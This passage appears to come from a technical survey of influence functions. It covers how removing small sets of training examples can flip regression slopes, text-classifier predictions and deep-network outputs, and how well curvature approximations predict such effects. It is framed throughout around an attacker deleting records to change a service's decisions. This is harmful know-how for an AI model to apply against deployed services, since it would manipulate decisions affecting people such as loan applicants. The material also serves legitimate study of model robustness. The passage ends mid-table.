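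$$\hat\theta_{-S} - \hat\theta = -\,\frac{\sum_{j \in S} x_j r_j}{\sum_{i \notin S} x_i^2}$$

Here $r_j$ is the residual, the actual $y$ minus the predicted $y$. The numerator is the upward pull lost by removing the points, and the denominator is the curvature from the remaining points.

| Removed points | Pull removed | Curvature left | New slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| One (1, 3) | 3 | 53 | −0.057 |
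| One (4, 0.5) | 2 | 38 | −0.053 |
| Both (1, 3) | 6 | 52 | −0.115 |
| One of each | 5 | 37 | −0.135 |
| Both (4, 0.5) | 4 | 22 | −0.182 |

The two (1, 3) points rank first by the exact effect of removing a single point, so static selection removes both and reaches −0.115. The best pair is the two (4, 0.5) points, whose removal reaches −0.182. More accurate single-removal scores can't fix this error, because the scores used here are already exact.

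This happens because the (4, 0.5) points have high leverage. Each supplies 16 of the 54 units of curvature, or 30 per cent, while each (1, 3) point supplies under 2 per cent. If only one (4, 0.5) point is removed, the other still limits how far the slope moves. Removing both cuts the curvature from 54 to 22, so the remaining points can move the slope much further. Statisticians call this masking, because each of two similar points hides the other's importance.

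Hu and colleagues give a formula for the simplest case. If $c$ identical points each have leverage $h$, removing all of them has

$$\frac{c\,(1-h)}{1 - c\,h}$$

times the effect of removing one. For the two (4, 0.5) points this is 3.45, and for the two (1, 3) points it is 2.04, barely more than the 2 that simple addition would predict. The ratio grows without limit as the copies together come to supply all of the curvature.

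Adaptive greedy selection removes the top-ranked example, refits the model, scores the remaining examples again and repeats. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kuschnig, Zens and Crespo Cuaresma, 2021) proposed it for regression as a response to masking. In the 24-point example, it first removes a (1, 3) point, because −0.057 is slightly lower than −0.053. After the refit, removing the other (1, 3) point would bring the slope to −0.115, but removing a (4, 0.5) point would bring it to −0.135, so it removes a (4, 0.5) point. This pair beats the static choice but isn't the best pair, because the method can't restore the first point it removed.

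With a third deletion, the adaptive method removes the other (4, 0.5) point and reaches −0.333, the lowest slope any three deletions can produce. Static selection reaches only −0.222. The adaptive method's early mistake therefore matters only when few deletions are allowed. If a decision flipped at a slope of −0.15, two deletions would be enough, but an attacker relying on either method would think three were necessary.

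### Masking in real data

Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, looked for the same failure in ordinary datasets by testing whether each method could reverse the sign of a regression slope by dropping at most 1 per cent of the data. One dataset recorded the activity of two genes in 65,539 mouse brain cells, with almost all values equal to zero. Adaptive selection found 172 cells, or 0.26 per cent, whose removal changed the slope from 0.536 to −0.003. Static selection was allowed to drop 656 cells and didn't reverse the sign, even when it ranked the cells by the exact effect of removing each one. In a sample of 340 house sales, three houses made the price appear to rise with the size of the swimming pool. Adaptive selection found all three, and static selection failed again.

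The points that static selection missed had extreme leverage and would have been visible in a simple plot of the data. Huang and colleagues found artificial datasets on which adaptive selection with exact single effects failed, but no realistic ones. They count any set within the 1 per cent limit that reverses the sign, which is an easier standard to meet than finding the best possible set. The same standard suits most attackers, who only need to flip a prediction within their budget.

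Adaptive selection is more accurate than static selection but slower, because it refits the model after every removal. On a simulated regression with 75,000 points and 50 parameters, static selection took 0.03 seconds and adaptive selection took 76 seconds. That is manageable for a regression, but a large neural network would need one training run per deletion.

Similar examples also make static scores less reliable for the reverse task, choosing which examples to keep. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) reports that small image classifiers trained on the examples with the best first-order scores did worse than classifiers trained on random selections. The paper tests selection for training rather than deletion, so it is only indirect evidence about attacks.

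### What rescoring repairs

Hu and colleagues identify three ways in which static selection fails in linear regression. First, plain influence scores ignore leverage. Dividing the scores by one minus the leverage corrects this, but it doesn't fix the other two problems, amplification and cancellation. In amplification, removing a group of examples has a larger effect than their separate effects suggest, as with the (4, 0.5) points. In cancellation, removing a second example undoes part of the effect of removing the first.

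The effects of removing different points can cancel when a fitted line has an intercept as well as a slope, but not when the points all pull a single slope the same way. For example, suppose a dataset has two points at (−1, 0), two at (0, 0), two at (1, 0), one at (−2, 5) and one at (2, −1). The fitted line predicts 0.5 at $x = 0$, and the attacker wants to lower that prediction. Removing only (−2, 5) lowers it to −0.077, and removing only (2, −1) lowers it to 0.385. These are the two largest reductions from single removals, but removing both points gives a prediction of exactly 0, which is worse for the attacker than removing (−2, 5) alone.

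The high point on the left tilts the line so steeply that it passes below (2, −1), which therefore pulls the line up. Without the high point, the line flattens and passes above (2, −1), which now pulls it down and helps the attacker. Adaptive selection rescores the points after the first removal, so it keeps (2, −1) and removes one of the (1, 0) points instead. This reaches −0.122, the best result for two deletions.

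Hu and colleagues prove that adaptive selection finds the best pair in their cancellation setting, provided that the pair includes the most influential single example. The proof doesn't extend to larger sets. The condition is essential because no later step corrects a wrong first choice, such as the one in the 24-point example. Rescoring therefore deals with cancellation but only partly with amplification. A standard theorem guarantees that greedy methods come close to the optimum when additions to a set bring diminishing returns. Amplification produces increasing returns, so Hu and colleagues don't expect that guarantee to hold here.

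They also compared the two methods on real data, using linear regression to predict concrete strength, logistic regression to classify waveforms, and a small two-layer neural network to classify handwritten digits. Adaptive selection had the larger average effect at every set size they tried in all three cases, and it had the larger effect on more of the individual test inputs. The neural network result is weaker evidence than the regression results because they averaged five training runs to reduce random variation and used approximations to save time.

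### An exact search for one slope

For a single least-squares slope, Konrad and Kuschnig found a fast method that always returns the best set of $k$ points to remove. It gives each point the score $x_j r_j + \eta\, x_j^2$, where the second term raises the score of points that contribute more curvature, and $\eta$ sets its weight. The method selects the $k$ points with the highest scores, sets $\eta$ to the change in slope from removing them, and repeats until the set stops changing.

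In the 24-point example, $\eta$ starts at 0, so the scores are 3 for the (1, 3) points and 2 for the (4, 0.5) points. The method selects both (1, 3) points, whose removal lowers the slope by 0.115. With $\eta = 0.115$, the scores become 3.1 and 3.8, and the method switches to both (4, 0.5) points. With $\eta = 0.182$, the same pair still has the highest scores, so the search stops. Unlike adaptive selection, this method can drop an early choice.

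The method handled a million points and 100,000 removals in under 0.2 seconds. Konrad and Kuschnig used it to check adaptive selection on seven trials of small loans, including the Mexican one. Adaptive selection usually came close to the largest possible change, although it often chose different households. In a Mongolian trial, however, it made poor choices when moving the effect in one direction, and fell further and further short of the largest possible change. Konrad and Kuschnig acknowledge that someone could misuse such a search to steer a model by choosing which records to remove. The method covers only effects with this ratio form. The predictions of a logistic regression or a neural network don't have it, so attackers on those models still depend on approximations.

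### When is a set's influence unusual?

The most influential set is selected from billions of possible sets, so it will have a large effect even in unremarkable data. *Testing Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2025) develops a test of whether an effect is larger than this selection would produce by chance. For linear regression, it derives the distribution that the maximum influence should follow. This is a Fréchet distribution if the set has a fixed size and the data contain many extreme values. It is a Gumbel distribution, under which huge effects are rarer, if the data have few extreme values or the set grows slowly with the dataset.

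To run the test, an analyst sets the suspicious set aside, divides the remaining data into blocks and uses adaptive selection to find the most influential set in each block. The analyst then estimates the distribution's parameters from the block results and uses the distribution to calculate the probability of an effect at least as large as the one observed.

The test result doesn't depend only on the size of the effect. In a dataset of 20,800 law students, removing 77 of them changed the coefficient for one racial category from −0.041 to +0.112, but this was within normal variation according to the test. Removing 17 students only moved the coefficient to −0.022, but this change was excessive ($p = 0.019$). In a housing dataset of 506 areas, removing six areas made a strong link between crime and house values statistically insignificant, which was also excessive ($p = 0.001$).

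The law-school result shows that removing a small set of examples can reverse a conclusion even when the set contains nothing anomalous. A service that screened its data for outliers might therefore not remove the sets a deletion attacker could use. The test assumes that inputs and residuals are independent, and no equivalent exists yet for classifiers.

### The smallest set that flips a text classifier

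Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, looked for a small set of training examples whose removal would change an individual prediction, which is also what an attacker would need to find. They wanted to help people contest automated decisions. For example, a student given a poor grade by an essay-marking program could argue that the few training essays behind the grade were irrelevant or wrongly labelled.

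Their first algorithm is static selection with a stopping rule. It estimates how much removing each training example would change the predicted probability for the target input, and sorts the examples by how far their removal would move that probability towards the threshold. It then adds up the estimates from the top of the list until the total is enough to cross the threshold. If the total is never enough, the algorithm reports that it found no set.

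The second algorithm tries to shrink that set. It shifts the parameters to their estimated values after the removal, then uses a Newton step from there to re-estimate the effect of each example in the set. If a smaller subset now seems sufficient, it keeps only that subset and repeats until the set stops shrinking. This took 2.3 passes on average. Unlike adaptive greedy selection, the algorithm rescores only the examples in its first candidate set, so it can't add an example that the first ranking missed because of masking.

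Yang and colleagues tested both algorithms on five tasks with two possible labels each: classifying the sentiment of film reviews, classifying the sentiment of tweets, identifying top-scoring essays, telling joy from sadness in short texts, and identifying hate speech. The model was always a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. Its inputs were either word counts or features from BERT, a pretrained language model that turns text into lists of numbers. When an algorithm found a set, they removed it and retrained the model to check whether the prediction flipped. In the table, the "found" and "flipped" figures are percentages of all test inputs, but the average set sizes cover only inputs for which the algorithms found a set.

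| Task (training examples) | Features | Set found | Flipped: first / second algorithm | Average size: first / second | Second as share of training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (6,920) | Word counts | 78% | 78% / 78% | 247 / 151 | 2.2% |
| | BERT | 79% | 76% / 72% | 484 / 303 | 4.4% |
| Essays (11,678) | Word counts | 12% | 12% / 11% | 352 / 134 | 1.1% |
| | BERT | 9% | 9% / 8% | 484 / 135 | 1.2% |
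| Emotions (9,025) | Word counts | 91% | 91% / 91% | 500 / 345 | 3.8% |
| | BERT | 83% | 78% / 71% | 524 / 327 | 3.6% |
| Hate speech (9,632) | Word counts | 67% | 65% / 60% | 808 / 415 | 4.3% |
| | BERT | 53% | 49% / 44% | 546 / 239 | 2.5% |
| Tweets (18,000) | Word counts | 99% | 98% / 91% | 345 / 177 | 1.0% |
| | BERT | 90% | 73% / 68% | 858 / 569 | 3.2% |

When the algorithms found a set, removing it usually flipped the prediction. The weakest case was tweets with BERT features, where the second algorithm found sets for 90 per cent of inputs but flipped only 68 per cent. The second algorithm's sets were between about 30 and 70 per cent smaller than the first's, but its rate of successful flips was up to seven percentage points lower. A smaller set leaves less room for error in the estimate, so an attacker who can delete more examples might do better to use the larger set or add a few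 examples to the smaller one.

The low figures for essays don't prove that the other predictions were safe. Only 10 per cent of the essays had the top label, and for most test essays the estimated effects of all the helpful removals combined didn't reach the threshold. But a model trained only on top essays would presumably predict the top label for almost every essay, so sets that flip these predictions should exist. Those sets may be very large, and estimates based on tiny changes in weight are unreliable for such large removals.

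Average set sizes ranged from 134 to 569 examples, or about 1 to 4 per cent of the training data. That is small for a data analyst but large for an attacker, who needs control over every example in the set. In the bank's 1,000 files, the same percentages would be roughly 10 to 44 borrowers. Set sizes also varied widely around the averages. For many inputs, removing a few dozen examples was enough, including some for which the model was confident in its prediction. Confidence and set size were related, but an attacker couldn't tell from the predicted probability alone how many examples had to be removed.

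In two cases, removing a single training example corrected a wrong prediction. The classifier had marked a favourable film review that mentioned "sex drugs and show tunes" as negative. The prediction flipped after the removal of one of the 6,920 training reviews, a negative one that described a "melange of sex psychology drugs and philosophy". In the other case, removing one of 11,678 training essays gave a top mark to an essay about a cyclist, which human graders had also rated highly. Yang and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations and don't report how often one removal is enough.

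Yang and colleagues also compared their ranking on the film reviews with alternatives such as similarity to the test review, similarity of gradients and random choice. When between 50 and 3,000 examples were removed, those chosen by their ranking changed the predicted probabilities most. With BERT features, the first algorithm handled all 872 test reviews in 3 seconds on ordinary processors, and the second took about 10 minutes. Both algorithms rely on a convex loss, and Yang and colleagues left more complex models to later work.

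## Why do influence estimates lose accuracy in deep networks?

Yang and colleagues tested logistic regressions, whose loss has a single minimum and whose Hessian is small enough to invert. A deep network's Hessian is far too large to invert, so researchers replace it with cruder approximations. Its loss also has many minima, and training usually stops before reaching one. Training again on the same data produces a different model, and the difference can be larger than the effect of deleting one example.

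### Substitutes for the inverse Hessian

An influence score is $v^\top H^{-1} g_j$, where $v$ is the gradient of the chosen output, $H$ is the Hessian, and $g_j$ is the gradient of the loss on training example $j$. GPT-2 small, a language model that is tiny by current standards, has 124 million parameters, so its Hessian has about 15 quadrillion entries. The work of inverting the Hessian grows with the cube of the number of parameters.

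The substitute that takes the least compute is the identity matrix. The score becomes $v^\top g_j$, which researchers call gradient similarity. It needs one gradient per training example and ignores curvature. TracIn (2020) sums these products over several checkpoints saved during training. Ignoring curvature can reverse a ranking. Suppose the loss has curvature 100 along one weight and 1 along another, and the target's gradient is (1, 1). A training example with gradient (2, 0) gets a similarity of 2, and one with gradient (0, 1) gets 1. With curvature included, their influence scores are 0.02 and 1.

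Iterative methods keep the Hessian but never write it down. LiSSA, which Koh and Liang used, relies on a matrix version of the geometric series:

$$H^{-1}v \approx \frac{1}{\sigma}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\Big(I-\frac{1}{\sigma}H\Big)^{t} v$$

The constant $\sigma$ must be large enough for the series to converge. Each term requires one multiplication by the Hessian, which a random batch of examples can approximate with little compute. The sum becomes exact as $T$ grows, but flat directions converge slowly. With $\sigma = 1$ and a curvature of 0.01, the correct inverse is 100, and the first 100 terms add up to only 63. Stopping early therefore treats flat directions as steeper than they are. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) used 5,000 to 10,000 terms and averaged five repeats.

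A network's Hessian may also have directions of negative curvature, which make the series diverge. To avoid this, researchers split the Hessian in two:

$$H = \sum_i J_i^\top H_i^{(u)} J_i \;+\; \sum_i\sum_k [e_i]_k\,\nabla^2 u_{i,k}$$

Here $u_i$ are the network's outputs on example $i$, $J_i$ are their derivatives with respect to the parameters, and $e_i$ and $H_i^{(u)}$ are the first and second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. The first sum is the Gauss-Newton matrix, which has no negative curvature for the usual losses. The second sum comes from the curvature of the outputs with respect to the parameters, and the approximation drops it. This causes little error if the network fits every training example almost perfectly, because $e_i$ is then close to zero.

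The Gauss-Newton matrix can still have zero curvature in some directions, so researchers use damping, which adds a small constant $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction. With $\lambda = 0.001$, the inverse hardly changes in a direction with curvature 0.1, but it falls from 10,000 to 909 in a direction with curvature 0.0001. The damped matrix is always invertible, but it is as large as the Hessian.

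K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) deals with the size. It first ignores all interactions between layers, which leaves one block of the matrix per layer. It then assumes that a layer's inputs are statistically independent of the gradients at its outputs, so that each block splits into two small matrices:

$$G_\ell \approx A_\ell \otimes S_\ell$$

$A_\ell$ holds the average products of the layer's inputs, $S_\ell$ holds those of its output gradients, and $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. The largest layers of GPT-2 small connect 768 units to 3,072. A full block for one of these layers would have about 5.6 trillion entries, while the two factors together have about 10 million. The assumption that inputs and output gradients are independent is false, since the network may make large errors on the same input patterns that activate a layer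 strongly. K-FAC therefore misjudges the curvature along many directions. EK-FAC, its eigenvalue-corrected version, takes another pass over the data to measure the curvature along each direction from actual gradients, but it keeps K-FAC's directions, so it can't correct any that are wrong.

Random projection shrinks the gradients themselves. TRAK multiplies each gradient by a random matrix that reduces it to $D$ numbers, then applies the damped Gauss-Newton formula to the short vectors:

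$$I_j \approx \tilde v^\top\big(\tilde G^\top \tilde G + \lambda I\big)^{-1}\tilde g_j$$

The rows of $\tilde G$ are the shortened training gradients. Once these are stored, each new target requires only one more gradient and a search through the stored vectors, but shortening the gradients discards everything outside the random subspace. Storage grows with $D$ times the number of examples, and the matrix to invert has $D^2$ entries. LoGRA and TrackStar save memory by projecting each layer's gradient matrix from both sides. TrackStar also scales the gradients to equal length so that a few huge ones don't dominate. This may help find relevant examples, but it discards the gradients' lengths, which partly determine how far a deletion moves the model.

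### Storage and speed in 2026

*LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) exploits regularities in the gradients to reduce the resources projection needs. It approximates each projected gradient matrix as the product of two thin matrices and stores those instead. In the largest layers of GPT-2 small, this reduces a 192 by 768 gradient from 147,456 numbers to 960. Such an approximation kept only 30 to 38 per cent of the gradients' squared size in GPT-2 small. But the saving allows a much larger $D$, which usually improved the scores more than storing each gradient accurately. LoRIF also keeps only the directions of greatest curvature, so it never forms the $D \times D$ matrix.

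The table compares the methods on GPT-2 small and 232,585 passages from Wikipedia. The last column is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which is the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs after retraining on subsets of the data. Here, the subsets are random halves.

| Method | Storage | Time for 487 targets | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | 575 GiB | 210 seconds | 0.06 |
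| TrackStar | 575 GiB | 241 seconds | 0.26 |
| LoGRA | 575 GiB | 211 seconds | 0.31 |
| LoRIF, compact | 17 GiB | 26 seconds | 0.21 |
| LoRIF, large | 511 GiB | 287 seconds | 0.34 |
| EK-FAC | 2 GiB | 20 hours | 0.39 |

The first three methods used projections of the same size, so the gap between gradient similarity and the other two comes mainly from how they treat curvature. EK-FAC was the most accurate but had to recompute every training gradient for each batch of targets.

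Li and colleagues also scored 3.8 million fine-tuning examples for Apertus-70B, a 70-billion-parameter language model. Preparing the largest index took about 200 hours on two high-end graphics processors, and scoring 1,000 targets then took 14 minutes. Retraining such a model many times was infeasible, so they tested the scores by training the model for one extra step on the highest-ranked examples. Training on LoRIF's top examples raised the probability of the target text about twice as much as training on LoGRA's. On GPT-2 small, this test agreed well with LDS across gradient-based methods. However, the test measures the effect of adding examples, so it gives only indirect evidence about deleting them from a model this large.

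### Early failures in deep networks

Koh and Liang reported success with influence functions on a network of about 2,600 parameters, which encouraged people to use them on much larger networks. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, checked whether this was justified. They began with Iris, a dataset of measurements from 150 flowers, and networks small enough to compute the Hessian exactly. They calculated the influence of training flowers on the test flower with the highest loss, then removed training flowers one at a time and continued training from the existing parameters.

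In a network with one hidden layer of five units, the rank correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.97 with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and 0.51 without it. The correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.56 as the layer grew from 8 to 50 units, and it was also considerably lower in a network with eight layers. In deeper networks, the loss curved more sharply and the straight-line estimate of how far the parameters would move was less accurate, especially beyond five layers.

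Basu and colleagues then tested larger image networks on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. For each test image, they removed the 40 training images with the highest scores, one at a time. The table gives rank correlations for networks trained with weight decay, ordered from shallowest to deepest.

| Network | MNIST, highest-loss image | MNIST, median-loss image | CIFAR-10, highest-loss image | CIFAR-10, median-loss image |
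|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.82 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

Each figure comes from a single test image, so small differences mean little, but the correlation on MNIST clearly declines as networks get larger. Weight decay has a less consistent effect. Without it, the small network's correlation on the highest-loss MNIST image dropped from 0.87 to 0.35, but ResNet18's correlation on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.42 to 0.69.

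Influence estimates were mostly more accurate for the test image that the model got most wrong than for a typical one. An attacker is more likely to target an input near the decision boundary, which would usually fall between these cases. Accuracy also varied across training images. For the small network, estimates were good for the 100 most influential images and much worse for images near the 30th percentile. That drop matters less to an attacker, who needs only the top of the ranking.

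On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, the correlations were below 0.15 for both test images that Basu and colleagues tried. As a control, they continued training for two more epochs (passes through the data) without removing any images, and the loss on one of the two test images changed by 0.679. Because the loss can change without any removal, a comparison that attributes the whole change to the removed image isn't a fair test of the estimates.

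### Were the tests fair?

Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (*Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, 2023) repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network size. They found no statistically significant effect of depth or width, and attributed the earlier result to a lack of repetition. However, they retrained only the last layer and calculated influence only for that layer. With the other layers fixed, the loss of an ordinary classifier is convex in the last layer's weights, which may have hidden any effect of depth. Weight decay did improve the estimates in their experiment, as it had for Basu and colleagues.

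They also question rank correlation as a measure of accuracy, showing two cases where it is about 0.85. In one, the estimates follow the true changes closely apart from their scale, and in the other they deviate widely.

Their other objection is that retraining from the existing parameters assumes the model stays near its old minimum. During retraining, the test loss settled smoothly on Iris but jumped sharply on MNIST, which suggests that the MNIST model had left its old minimum and that the influence estimate no longer applied to it.

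Epifano and colleagues conclude that flawed tests can't prove influence estimates wrong. Such tests also can't confirm the estimates, and the correlations were still poor when Epifano and colleagues ran their own tests on larger networks. The result of retraining, however messy, matters to someone who wants to change a prediction.

### A different question from retraining

Bae and colleagues offer the most complete explanation of the mismatch. They start from true retraining, change one thing at a time until they reach the influence estimate, and measure how much the network's outputs change at each step.

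Influence estimates first replace retraining from scratch with continued training from the existing parameters. In a convex model both reach the same parameters, but a deep network has many minima, and the starting point affects which one training reaches. The estimates then add a damping term $\lambda$ to the curvature. This has the same effect as penalising the new parameters for moving away from the old ones, so a damped estimate describes a model trained under that penalty.

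The third change deals with early stopping. If training stopped before reaching a minimum, continuing without example $j$ mostly shows the effect of training for longer. Bae and colleagues therefore replace the training loss with one that the current parameters $\theta^s$ already minimise. The solution is the proximal Bregman response function:

$$\arg\min_\theta\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_i D_i(u_i, u_i^s)\;-\;\frac{1}{n}\,\ell_j(\theta)\;+\;\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta^s\|^2$$

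Here $u_i$ and $u_i^s$ are the network's outputs on example $i$ with the new and current parameters. $D_i$ is a Bregman divergence, the amount by which the loss at the new outputs exceeds a straight-line prediction made from the current ones:

$$D_i(u_i,u_i^s)=L_i(u_i)-L_i(u_i^s)-\nabla L_i(u_i^s)^\top(u_i-u_i^s)$$

where $L_i$ is the loss on example $i$ as a function of the outputs. The divergence is zero at the current outputs and never negative. For the usual losses, minimising it amounts to training on the network's own predictions in place of the true labels. The second term raises the loss on the deleted example, and the third is the penalty from damping. Together, they describe a model that gets worse at example $j$ but otherwise changes its predictions and parameters as little as possible.

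A practical influence estimate adds two approximations to this function. It treats the response as a straight line, and it solves for the inverse Hessian only roughly. The table shows how far each change moved the outputs, averaged over 20 randomly chosen deletions. Output scales differ between models, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Model and data | Starting point | Damping | Early stopping | Straight line | Solver |
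|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, tumour data | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Two-layer network, clothing images | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Eight-layer autoencoder, MNIST | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
| Two-layer language model, news text | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

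In all four networks, the errors from the linear approximation and the solver were much smaller than the other differences. The rank correlations between estimated and actual changes in test loss are consistent with this. For a fully connected network on MNIST, the correlation was 0.01 for retraining from scratch, 0.35 for continued training and 0.99 for the proximal Bregman response function. For ResNet-20, the correlations were −0.06, 0.09 and 0.76.

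These deletions were random, so most had tiny effects that are hard to predict. Basu and colleagues tested highly ranked examples and found higher correlations for similar networks. An attacker's top choices would therefore probably do better than the near-zero figures suggest.

As a control, Bae and colleagues also continued training twice, once with the full data and once without the example, and used the difference between the two results. The Pearson correlation between this difference and the influence estimates was much higher than before, rising from 0.05 to 0.69 on clothing images and from 0.44 to 0.92 in a regression on building energy data. Much of the apparent failure was therefore due to drift that would have happened without any deletion. An attacker can't subtract this drift, because it also changes the service's final prediction.

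In further tests on MNIST, longer training reduced the effect of early stopping, and weight decay reduced all the discrepancies. More damping made the solver more accurate but moved the estimate further from the result of retraining. Removing more examples sharply increased the error from the straight-line approximation and made the starting point matter more. Bae and colleagues found no strong relationship between the discrepancies and network depth, contrary to Basu and colleagues.

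*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) concludes that influence functions accurately approximate the proximal Bregman response function rather than the effect of retraining, and that this function can replace retraining as the standard for testing them. *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions* (2024) adopts this standard. The function avoids the randomness of retraining and is still useful for tasks such as finding mislabelled data. But agreement with it doesn't show that a deletion will have the predicted effect on a retrained model.

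How much this matters to an attacker depends on how the service unlearns. If the service applies a second-order update like that of Warnecke and colleagues, it calculates the same quantity as the attacker, so the attacker's estimate can be accurate even if it poorly predicts the effect of retraining. If the service takes one small step of gradient ascent, gradient similarity is the right score. If it retrains from scratch, as most exact methods require, every discrepancy in the table adds to the attacker's error, so influence estimates should be least reliable against such services.

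### The same data, a different model

Because training involves chance, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, treat each training run as one draw from a probability distribution over models. Deleting an example changes the distribution, and a second run is just another draw. They define an example's distributional influence as

$$\Delta\big(\mu_D,\;\mu_{D\setminus j}\big)$$

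where $\mu_D$ and $\mu_{D\setminus j}$ are the distributions of the chosen output after training with and without example $j$, and $\Delta$ measures the difference between them. It can compare their means, their variances or their whole shapes.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that comparing influence estimates with leave-one-out retraining mostly measures noise, because removing one example from a large dataset hardly changes the distribution of outputs across training runs. Previous studies had treated the low correlations as a failure of influence functions. Suppose a deletion shifts the average output by a tenth of the standard deviation between runs. For the shift to exceed two standard errors, a researcher would need about 800 training runs with the example and 800 without it, but most tests have used one of each.

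The service normally trains only one new model, so an attacker can change only the odds of a given outcome. Suppose the loan applicant's score averages 0.52 over many training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.03. Her score would fall below 0.5 in about 25 per cent of runs even without an attack. Deletions that lower the average to 0.48 raise this to about 75 per cent. An attack can therefore fail by chance even if the attacker's estimate was exactly right, or succeed even if the deletions had no effect.

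Deletions can also change the spread of predictions. In a small regression problem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that removing one training point shifted the average prediction most, while removing another shifted it only modestly but made predictions far more variable. Greater variability could help an attacker whose target is far from the threshold. If an applicant's scores average 0.60, raising the standard deviation from 0.03 to 0.10 increases her chance of rejection from about 0.04 per cent to 16 per cent. A ranking by average effect would miss training examples whose removal mainly increases variability.

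The distributional view also explains why influence functions can work without a convex loss. Let $r_t$ be the rate at which the parameters at step $t$ change as example $j$ loses weight. Differentiating one step of training gives

$$r_{t+1} = (I-\eta_t H_t)\,r_t + \eta_t\,b_t\,g_j(\theta_t)$$

$H_t$ is the Hessian of the average loss on the current batch, $\eta_t$ is the learning rate, and $b_t$ is one divided by the batch size if the batch contains example $j$ and zero otherwise. Each appearance of the example adds to $r$, and curvature shrinks the contributions from earlier steps. Near a minimum, these two effects balance on average when $Hr = g_j$, so $r$ settles at $H^{-1}g_j$, which is the influence function. Metagradient methods instead follow the derivative through every step, which takes more compute but is usually more accurate.

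Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove this convergence for training that ends at a local minimum, if the learning rate shrinks suitably and some further conditions hold. The result leaves out movement along completely flat directions, but this omission made little difference in their experiments. On a regression task about concrete strength, the correlation between the two calculations reached about 90 per cent late in training. The theorem doesn't cover networks whose training stops early, and stopping early accounted for the largest discrepancy in the language model that Bae and colleagues tested.

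If each trained model is one draw, averaging scores over several models should give a better estimate of the average effect. Li and colleagues did this in a test of single deletions. They chose 50 of 1,024 training passages at random and trained GPT-2 small on all the passages and without each of the 50, using 50 random seeds, for a total of 2,550 training runs. Runs with the same seed shared their starting parameters and data order, which removed much of the noise. The scores' average rank correlation with the actual effects was modest but clearly above zero, at 0.40 for LoRIF and 0.36 for LoGRA. Some noise remains even after 50 seeds, so we can't tell from this test how much of the shortfall comes from the approximations.

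### How much does better curvature help?

Better curvature may still be worth the effort despite the small solver errors in the study by Bae and colleagues. They used thousands of iterations on small networks and didn't test K-FAC or random projection, which discard much more information. In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) tested several of these approximations against retraining, using 1,797 tiny images of handwritten digits and networks small enough for an exact Hessian. For each setting, they trained about 5,000 models on random halves of the data to calculate LDS.

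More accurate curvature consistently gave better scores. The exact Hessian was at least as good as the Gauss-Newton matrix. Next came the Gauss-Newton matrix without interactions between layers, then EK-FAC, then K-FAC. The table shows how much each simplification contributed to the total fall in LDS from the exact Hessian to K-FAC in an eight-layer network. A negative share means the step slightly improved the scores.

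| Simplification | After 10 epochs | After 100 epochs | After 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Hessian to Gauss-Newton | 72% | 19% | 5% |
| Ignoring interactions between layers | 13% | 26% | 47% |
| Factoring each layer (EK-FAC) | −2% | 30% | 9% |
| Dropping the eigenvalue correction (K-FAC) | 18% | 24% | 39% |

Early in training, the network still makes large errors, so the term that Gauss-Newton drops is important. After 10 epochs, it accounted for most of the loss in accuracy, though for only 3.5 per cent of the error in the curvature. Later that term shrinks, and the interactions between layers matter more. The columns show shares of the total loss in accuracy, which shrank as training went on, so a large share after 1,000 epochs doesn't mean a large loss.

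*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) left out the eigenvalue correction because it didn't clearly improve the results. The paper applied plain K-FAC to compressed gradients from GPT-2-type models and tested whether high scores pick out the training sentences from which a model learned a grammatical pattern or a fact. The highest-scoring sentences were relevant on average, but they didn't always contain the pattern or fact itself.

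Hong and colleagues caution that their ordering of methods may not hold for convolutional networks or transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Even in their small networks, adding layers lowered the LDS of every method, including the one that used the exact Hessian.

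## How well do current scores predict the effect of real removals?

Hong and colleagues judged approximations by LDS, which tests predictions for randomly chosen removals, but an attacker would remove the examples with the highest scores. How well scores do on random removals doesn't settle whether the top ten examples are right, since even scores that do badly can put some useful examples there. An attacker therefore needs evidence from experiments that remove top-ranked examples and retrain. Such experiments are rarer, and most recent progress has been on random removals.

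### What LDS measures

*Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022) introduced linear datamodels, which predict a network's output by adding up one number for each example in the training set. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) measures how well a set of influence scores works as such a model. Researchers draw random subsets of the training data and retrain the network without each one. They predict the change for each subset by summing its examples' scores, then compute the rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes. They usually average this correlation over many targets.

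Suppose six training examples, A to F, have scores of 0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0, −0.2 and −0.4, and a researcher removes five random pairs.

| Removed pair | Predicted change | Actual change | Predicted rank | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
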